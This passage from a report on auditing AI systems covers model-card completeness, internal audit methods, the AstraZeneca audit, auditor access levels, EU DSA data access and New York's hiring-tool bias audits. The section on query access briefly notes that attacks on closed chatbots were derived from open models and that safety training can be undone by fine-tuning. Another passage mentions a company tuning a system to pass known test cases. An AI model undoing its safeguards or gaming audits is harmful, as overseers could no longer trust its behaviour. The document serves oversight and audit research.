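Privacy is the more serious concern. The log holds the incomes and debts of every applicant, including those who never became customers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh point out that such records can harm people if they leak and may attract interest from law enforcement or surveillance programmes. The bank can limit access, encrypt the records, log who opens them and delete them on a fixed date. It can often keep old models and settings longer because they usually contain much less personal information than the applications, but it should first check whether a model has memorised any customer's details.

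### How complete the documents are

Public model cards give some idea of how much developers write down. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models. Of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

Of the 32,111 model cards, 74.3 percent had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations and 15.4 percent had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded cards, the shares were higher but still less than half, at 39 percent for limitations and 47 percent for evaluation.

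Writing a model card takes little time when the information is already known. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and needed 40 minutes for each on average. The models' downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. But a developer that never measured errors by group would have to run those tests before writing the card. Software can fill in some fields, and about 85 percent of the few sections on environmental impact seem to have been produced this way.

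The newest large study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), found much the same gaps across 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a tool that turns the public information about a model into a machine-readable inventory, called an AI bill of materials. The inventories scored an average of 19.5 percent for model-card documentation. Technical limitations appeared in 16.7 percent of them and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8 percent.

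The share with limitations is almost the same as in 2022, although the samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend. Some other figures are doubtful. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet Liang and colleagues had analysed many such sections in the earlier cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so a zero may mean only that the tool missed the information.

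The most popular models look better documented. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that, of the 500 models most downloaded in January 2026, 99.6 percent had a model card and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. But they looked for safety-related keywords, which a developer can include without having tested anything. They complain that many cards only warn that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested it or which failures they saw. Within the 500, the amount of documentation depended on the developer and hardly at all on the number of downloads.

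Public documents tend to cover technical details best. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 of 100 model cards described the model's architecture, while over 80 had nothing on interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model gives its answers. All four studies looked at public documents for downloadable models, so they do not cover the records that a bank or software firm keeps internally.

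### An internal audit in five stages

Internal auditors can look in those files. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, set out a method for internal auditors to check a system against the organisation's stated principles before release. They expect the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to the usual pace of AI development. Each stage produces documents that feed into the final report.

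| Stage | What the auditors do | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose, the principles that apply and who could suffer harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people and components involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development team has produced the required documents | Completed checklist; datasheets and model cards |
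| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what must change | Final failure analysis; plan for fixes; design history file; summary report |

The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, holds the evidence of how a team developed a product so that a later auditor can reconstruct the important decisions. It serves the same purpose as an audit trail for a single loan, but covers the development of a whole system.

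Raji and colleagues try the method on two imaginary projects at a consulting firm. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. They find in the documents that only 22 percent of the people in the training photographs are over 46. In testing, the booth works worse for underrepresented groups. The auditors also note a privacy risk, because the booth handles images of faces. At the reflection stage, the firm could retrain the model on more varied photographs, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer chooses it, and explain how it stores the pictures. It could then release the booth.

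The other project is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors may find that the team can't reduce these risks enough, and the firm may cancel the project. Canceling is much easier before release than after a government agency has come to depend on the tool.

Both projects are invented, so they show how the method works but are not evidence that it finds more problems than ordinary testing. The method also doesn't establish what results are acceptable. If the booth recognises 98 percent of young people's smiles and 91 percent of older people's, auditors can't use a principle such as "fairness" to work out whether the seven-point gap is acceptable. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until it does, the organisation should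 set its own before the test, when nobody yet knows which thresholds the product would meet.

### Scoring possible failures

The list that the auditors begin during mapping is a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers in aerospace and many other industries use to work out what could go wrong. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. Raji and colleagues do not prescribe this formula, and their own risk chart uses only "high", "mid" and "low". The bank might score two failures of its loan system like this.

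| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System counts another person's missed payments | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| System loses a payslip, and the delay costs the applicant a cheaper rate | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

The bank would probably deal with the missed payments first, which may be right. But 168 doesn't mean that this failure is 2.8 times as bad as the other, because the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established by how much, and multiplying the ranks treats them as measured quantities.

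The product can even put the failures in the wrong order. Suppose the bank later collects figures for 100,000 applications. In 10 of them, the system counted the wrong person's missed payments. Staff noticed none of these cases, and each cost the applicant €5,000, for a total of €50,000. The system also lost 1,000 payslips. Staff found 800 in time, and the other 200 cost the applicants €500 each, for a total of €100,000. The ranks in the table were all in the right order, since the first failure was more severe, rarer and harder to detect. Yet the second, with the much lower product, did twice as much damage.

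A severe failure can also have a low product. A failure that could make a family lose its home might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which gives 60, the same as for a lost payslip. The team can also lower a product without helping anyone. If the bank introduces a yearly check for mixed-up payments and lowers the detection score from 7 to 2, the product falls from 168 to 48, but the applicants will still have lost their loans by the time the check takes place.

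The scores are still useful for starting a discussion and deciding what to test first. The bank should examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores, and replace the ranks with counts from its error register as these become available. The total amount lost is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a loss of €5,000 can ruin one person, while ten people could each absorb a loss of €500.

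### The AstraZeneca audit

Detailed accounts of real audits against a company's own principles are rare. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent one. They attended meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The company, which had more than 76,000 employees, had published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020. It then wrote a document that turned them into more concrete commitments, produced an online guide for staff and set up a board to review high-risk uses.

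An outside professional services firm audited AstraZeneca in the last quarter of 2021. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the results were for the company's own decision-makers. The auditors examined how the company governed AI in general and then looked closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents but did not review code, datasets or model outputs, and one employee remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

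That employee had a point, because an audit of this kind, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can't establish whether a particular system is fair. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it needs less access to confidential data and can improve systems that the company has not built yet. They concede that it can't verify what effects a system will have over time.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 introducing AI governance across the company. This expense is modest for a company with $26 billion in annual turnover, but a small firm could hardly afford it, and technical tests would have cost extra. However, Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software fault can cost up to 15 times as much in the testing phase as in the design phase.

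Most of the obstacles were organisational. People disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that his team didn't do AI, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical methods. AstraZeneca gave examples rather than a strict definition. The rules didn't cover a routine statistical test, but they did cover an automated test that assigned patients to different groups in a clinical trial.

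This was practical, but it made a full inventory of systems hard to compile. Without one, the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for close review, much as New York relied on its agencies to report their own tools.

The company's structure also caused trouble, because its business areas operated independently and understood risk differently. Research staff thought mainly of patients and privacy, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. It took more than six months to agree on the principles and another year to spread them through the company, and some employees still had not heard of the document when the auditors arrived.

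Systems bought from suppliers were also hard to audit. AstraZeneca wanted robust and inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully examine the data behind these systems. One participant had asked an outside partner for the data and did not get it. If a company audits only the systems it builds, its staff may also be tempted to buy those that would attract the most questions.

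The auditors learned more from open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, than they would have from a checklist. Managers also discussed the principles with their teams because the audit was approaching, although one interviewee worried that preparing for it was becoming an end in itself.

The study provides good evidence that such an audit is feasible and of the obstacles it faces. It did not measure whether any AI system became safer or fairer as a result. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the authors disclose, and they could not publish everything they saw. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) extends the account to two years and reports that the company got valuable feedback from the external review. However, three of its authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the governance programme.

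### What internal auditors see, and whom they answer to

According to Raji and colleagues, outside auditors can often only query a finished system and study its answers. An outsider who submitted test applications to the bank might find that it refuses self-employed people too often. An internal auditor who compared earlier versions of the model and interviewed the engineers might also learn that the team had known this for months and postponed the fix to meet a launch date. In the Robodebt case, the strongest evidence against the scheme included legal warnings in the government's files, which nobody could have found by testing the software.

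But internal auditors share the interests of the employer they are judging, and Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can become "acts of reputation management". An auditor who recommends cancelling a product may risk losing a promotion, and managers can narrow an audit's scope or ignore its result without outsiders knowing. Hiring an outside firm, as AstraZeneca did, only partly solves this, because the client still pays the firm and decides who sees the report.

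An organisation can give its auditors more independence. In finance, internal auditors typically have free access to records and people, and the head of internal audit decides how they work. The bank could copy this arrangement, have its AI auditors report to the board instead of the head of lending, and require any executive who releases a system against their advice to sign a written explanation. It should also keep the test files and the design history file clear enough that an outside auditor, if given access, could repeat the tests and check whether the internal report was honest.

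## Giving outsiders the access an audit needs

An outside auditor needs access to an organisation's system to repeat its tests or run better ones. The kind of access she gets determines which conclusions she can reach.

### Six kinds of access

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a bank's loan model treats self-employed people worse than employees. Public outputs, such as complaints on a consumer website, may show that the bank refused 30 self-employed people, but not how many it accepted. If the auditor can query the model, she can submit 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the type of work. If the model refuses only the self-employed applicant in 10 pairs and treats both applicants alike in the rest, she has good evidence of a difference, though the difference looks small.

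It may look larger once she sees the scores. In one of the 190 matching pairs, the employee scored 48 and the self-employed applicant 31. The bank accepts applicants who score 50 or more, so it refused both, but being self-employed lowered the second applicant's score by 17 points.

Model internals include the numbers a model learned in training (its weights) and the values it computes while processing an input (its activations). The auditor can use these to look for the part of the model that lowers the score. The auditor may then find very few examples of self-employed people in the training data, and an engineer may explain in an interview why nobody added more.

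| Access | Conclusions it can support | Conclusions it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Certain harmful results occurred | How common they are; whether the system caused them |
| Queries through an interface | A failure exists; how often it occurs on the inputs tested | No serious failure exists; why a failure occurs |
| Scores and probabilities | How close decisions were to the cut-off; whether small biases lie behind identical decisions | What produced the scores |
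| Model internals | Which rare inputs make the model fail; what information it holds about a person; what abilities it has but normally doesn't show | Whether the training data was suitable; how staff use the system |
| Training data and documents | Whom the data leaves out; what the developer tested and knew | How the current version behaves |
| Interviews with staff | Who made a decision and why; where practice differs from the manual | Whether the staff's account is true |

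Someone with every weight in the model still can't see which tests the developer skipped, so a thorough audit combines several kinds of access.

### Whether queries are enough

Many outside audits of leading AI systems have relied on queries alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this "black-box" access is too weak. The paper recommends adding "white-box" access to a system's internals and "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and the developer's own test results.

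Casper and colleagues mainly argue that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If an auditor tries 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use and finds no failure, she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A system with a million uses a month could still fail nearly 1,000 times in that month, and the rarest failures may need an input that nobody would think to try. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, by first working them out on an open model.

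Queries also test the whole product at once. If a chatbot refuses to give dangerous advice, an auditor can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter is blocking its answers. She also can't tell how easily someone could undo the model's safety training. In several experiments, training the model on a small number of harmful examples was enough. To test for this weakness, she needs permission to train a copy of the model further.

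A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor may worry, for instance, that a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. She can query it for months and find only individual examples. If she finds that nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, she has stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. Casper and colleagues also rely on many separate technical studies instead of comparing audits of one system at different levels of access, so it is unclear how much more a typical audit would find with greater access.

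The case for limited access is that it is cheap, works on any model and exposes fewer secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, but leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Queries can establish that the bank treats self-employed people differently, but they cannot certify that a model has no dangerous abilities. An audit report should state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend, so that readers can judge whether it supports the conclusion.

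### Audits without the organisation's consent

An organisation that commissions an audit can grant all six kinds of access by contract, but the auditor then depends on that organisation for payment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the auditors have mostly limited themselves to checking procedures. The social network X received the only critical report in the first round and then switched auditors.

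Researchers and journalists who audit a system without the company's consent choose their own questions, but the company can stop them. It may forbid automated queries or scraping (collecting data from web pages with software) in its terms of service, or ban their accounts halfway through a study. It may also sue them, as X has done to researchers, or threaten to. Facebook threatened to sue the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

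A company can also close the interface or make it too expensive. X ended Twitter's free data programme and steered researchers towards a service that costs at least $5,000 a month, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. Even an open interface may not provide the data a study needs.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily protect people who test their systems in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. The company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both protections, because a promise not to sue is little help if the company closes their account before they finish testing.

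The difficult question is who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic offered some legal protection in 2024 but kept that decision at their own "sole discretion", which the proposal rejects. Under that arrangement, a researcher whose findings embarrass a company depends on that company's judgement. X has since agreed to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data, but only after a fine. Anyone relying on a company's current policy should check whether it covers faults such as bias as well as security flaws, whether it protects researchers' accounts, and who settles disputes.

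Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who make them, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. The shared system matters because a flaw in the model behind a city's chatbot may affect hundreds of other products, and the researcher can't know which ones.

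These measures protect auditors but don't oblige anyone to act on their findings. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI developers accountable without institutions that give third parties a real role. The Digital Services Act is a large attempt to build such institutions.

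### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from services that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month, such as Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. Its record is useful evidence of what happens when a law compels companies to share data with outsiders, though it doesn't help anyone audit a bank's loan model.

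Researchers can request data in two ways. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, lets them apply to the company for data that is already public on the service. Article 40(4) lets them apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as a platform's instructions to its moderators, and these applications opened in October 2025. Ireland's regulator makes most of the decisions because most of the companies have their EU base there.

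On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections, according to the European Commission (2025). Those who want internal data must also belong to a research institution.

#### Public data

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh and Seiling report that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months and approved none. It later had three employees working on them part-time, and in May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. The Commission found that X could not reject researchers just because they had no institutional affiliation or lived outside the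 EU, and that banning eligible researchers from scraping directly contradicts Article 40(12).

X has promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping. The European Commission has given it six months from July 2026 to deliver them and then submit an external audit, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points in response. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. It argues that the Commission reads Article 40(12) too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join the challenge.

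Enforcement against other companies has been slower. AliExpress gave the Commission binding commitments. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. The findings against Meta were still unresolved on 30 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). But researchers may not have to wait for the Commission. Tech Policy Press reports that a Berlin court, in a case about X, confirmed that Article 40(12) gives researchers themselves a right to data.

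Even researchers whom a company approves may get a poor picture of its service. Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the feeds delivered, and then searched the companies' official research tools for the same posts. Meta's tool leaves out accounts with few followers, which alone excluded 49 percent of the Instagram posts that users had seen. TikTok's tool provides 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sends to a browser. Most of the missing fields show how the platform treats a post, such as moderation labels and signs that it has reduced the post's reach.

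Between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. A researcher who used the official tool to count illegal posts would miss many that TikTok had removed, including some that millions of people had already seen. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had scraped the feeds themselves. The promised audit of X should likewise compare the official data with what users see, because it will reveal little if it only checks that an application form exists.

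#### Internal data

Internal data has been much harder to get. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. It said they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained what they would publish. It also found that they had not proved their status as researchers, although they work full-time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

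Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application for data access as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible, but it favours large institutions. They accept strict safeguards for such sensitive data and partly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance.

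Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September that regulators had approved none, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. AlgorithmWatch had announced a request in the week the access route opened, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for an approval.

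Article 40 will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's duties under the Act start in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but that many conversations don't involve a web search. It is still unsettled how far researchers can demand data about those conversations.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

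Companies object that auditors may leak trade secrets or personal data, and that a stolen model could help criminals. These risks are real, but companies can reduce them without refusing access.

To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their own calculations on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version. Some combinations of results would still let a person reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to a particular request, and someone else should decide whether the objection is justified.

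For the most sensitive work, auditors can visit a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, follow common professional standards and must avoid conflicts of interest, and AI auditors could do the same. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

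Personal data needs its own protection. The bank's auditor could study real loan applications in the secure room and take out only totals that each cover at least ten people. A company's claim that data is too sensitive for auditors is weak if the company already sells that data, as X did with much of the data it withheld from researchers.

The parties should agree on redaction rules before the audit begins. The rules might let the bank remove personal details and the exact formula for its scores, but not error rates or conclusions. The auditor should mark every removal and be free to say publicly if a removal changes the meaning of the report. Redaction can remove information that readers need to judge a company's conduct. For example, most of the figures on how many researchers X accepted are redacted in the copy of the decision on X that a US congressional committee released in January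 2026.

If only the auditor sees the scoring formula, applicants can't tailor their applications to it. But the company may learn the test cases and adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can publish her method in advance but keep the test cases secret until the audit is over, then write new ones for the next audit.

### Checking that the auditor sees the deployed system

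An audited party may, by mistake or on purpose, show the auditor a different system from the one its customers use, such as a newer version or one with different settings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says an advantage of queries is that the answers reflect how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the queries reach the deployed system.

One check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The bank gives the auditor the hash of the model and its settings. On a date she chooses, she watches staff recalculate it from the files on the live servers and checks that the two hashes match. A match proves that the files are identical without revealing their contents, but the bank might still process some applications on another server. A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge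 proof, can establish that a particular answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret, but it takes far more computing power than running the model.

The auditor can also send the same inputs through an ordinary customer account and through the audit interface, without telling the bank which account is hers. With a language model, she has to compare many answers from each, because the same input can produce different answers.

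Finally, she can draw past decisions at random from the audit trail and rerun them on the model the bank gave her. This takes a large sample. Suppose the bank uses a different model for one applicant in 50, and the two models disagree on a tenth of applicants. Only one decision in 500 will come out differently when rerun. If she reruns 150 decisions, she has about a 26 percent chance of seeing a mismatch, and she needs about 1,500 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

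## Auditing a deployed system: New York's hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year from an independent auditor and to publish the results. The law specifies what to measure and what to publish, which an auditor would otherwise have to decide. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate such audits for commercial products. There are now more than three years of evidence on how a compulsory third-party audit works.

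### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion. Most employers rent these tools from a vendor, but the employer is responsible for complying with the law. An employer may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. The auditor must calculate how often the tool favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, but does not have to do so for age or disability.

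The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, and the rule requires no licence or qualification.

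Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city and explain how to request a different selection process, but it doesn't have to provide one.

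Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from using a tool because of its audit results. If an audit finds that a tool picks men twice as often as women, the employer can publish that finding and keep using the tool, though it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination, which a different city agency enforces. Wright and colleagues explain that Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers whose tools look unfair, which gives employers and vendors a reason to use fairer ones. For this to work, applicants must be able to find and understand the audit, and be in a position to apply elsewhere.

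The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. DCWP illustrated the last case with recruiters who pick ten applicants to interview and then use software to remove those who are not a "good fit".

Suppose two employers use the same software to help decide whom to interview. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent and gives a recruiter's rating and a written test 30 percent each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score and the recruiter's rating 40 percent each and the test 20 percent. It doesn't need an audit, even though the score still counts for 40 percent. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether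 an employer needs an audit.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants from group A and 800 from group B.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
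| Group B | 800 | 360 | 0.45 | 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90 |

If the tool had selected group B at group A's rate, it would have picked 400 of its members instead of 360.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median (the middle score of the whole sample) and compares those shares in the same way. This comparison is a poor guide if the employer selects only a few applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 520 from A and 480 from B score above the median. B's ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are from A and 60 from B, B's ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. The employer doesn't have to publish this second ratio.

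Before DCWP completed the rule, the auditing firm Holistic AI gave a related warning in a comment that appears on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. It said that scores clustered around two separate points could make the measure misleading.

### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, a threshold from a guideline of the US federal agencies that deal with job discrimination. The guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anybody intended it. Group B's ratio of 0.90 is above this threshold. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this or any other threshold.

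Wright and colleagues call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, and employers have a strong incentive to stay above 0.8 to reduce scrutiny. The ratio can't settle whether a tool discriminates, partly because it ignores group size. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

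With large groups, the rule can miss a real difference. If a tool selects 50,000 of 100,000 people in one group and 42,000 of 100,000 in another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.84. That is above the rule's threshold, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 8,000 people.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A tool that accepts 99 percent of one group and 90 percent of another has an impact ratio of 0.91, but it rejects the second group ten times as often. An auditor would help readers much more by publishing the counts and a confidence interval alongside the ratio than by only marking the ratio as above or below 0.8.

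### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and most of the others are at universities. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool used for one type of job. This took six researchers hundreds of hours because DCWP keeps no public collection. Some employers had also erased earlier results by posting a new report at the same web address as the old one.

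Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. The results in Wright and colleagues' smaller collection seem much better, since Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 percent of its 386 ratios were above 0.8.

The two results are compatible. A full audit has 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 4 percent of ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about 60 percent of full audits would contain at least one. The 53 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of tools that discriminate. It is more useful to check whether the same group has a low ratio year after year and has enough applicants for the ratio to be meaningful.

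Auditors of New York's hiring tools may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they publish the group's numbers and justify the exclusion. This avoids ratios that depend on one or two people, but it has often left Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants without a ratio. Comparing years is hard because Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the employers without a successor report may have stopped using the tool.

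Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86 percent of the audit reports, or the type of job in 62 percent. In 54 percent, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, since the benchmark is supposed to be the group with the highest rate, but auditors disagreed about which groups could be the benchmark. Some selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

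### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In several reports, this information was incomplete for more than half of the applicants. The auditor must publish the number of applicants with missing information but leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 200 people whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much these people could change a group's ratio by assuming they all belong to that group. If *s* is the number of people selected from the group, *n* is the number of known applicants in the group, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). To get the limits for the ratio, they divide both of these by the selection rate of the most selected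 group, which they leave unchanged.

| Assumption about the 200 people | Group B's selection rate | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audits | 360 ÷ 800 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All in B, and the tool selected none | 360 ÷ 1,000 = 0.36 | 0.72 |
| All in B, and the tool selected all | 560 ÷ 1,000 = 0.56 | 1.12 |

The published ratio of 0.90 could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. At 1.12, group B would have the higher rate, so under the city's definition B would become the benchmark and A would have a ratio of 0.89.

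Gerchick and colleagues did this for the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but for 70 percent of the ratios the lower limit was below it. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. Under the milder assumption that they divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share falls to 28 percent.

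In the example, the milder assumption puts about 89 of the 200 people in group B, whose ratio then lies between 0.81 and 1.01. This assumption is more realistic, but it could still be wrong if members of one group are more reluctant to state their race. Even under this assumption, 28 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, depending on what happened to the people the auditor didn't count.

The employer can usually find out what share of the unknown applicants it selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing that rate, which the law doesn't require. If the tool selected 60 of the 200, its rate for them was 30 percent, well below that of either known group, and somebody should ask why. If all 200 were in group B, that group's ratio would be 0.84. But if the 140 rejected applicants were in B and the 60 selected ones in A, B's ratio would still be about 0.72. To narrow the range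 much further, the auditor would have to learn more about who the unknown applicants are.

### Pooled and invented data

An audit should normally use historical data, the records of how the tool treated real applicants. Three-quarters of the reports did. The data may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on this pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling helps small firms with too few applicants for a meaningful test, but it can hide the tool's results at a particular firm.

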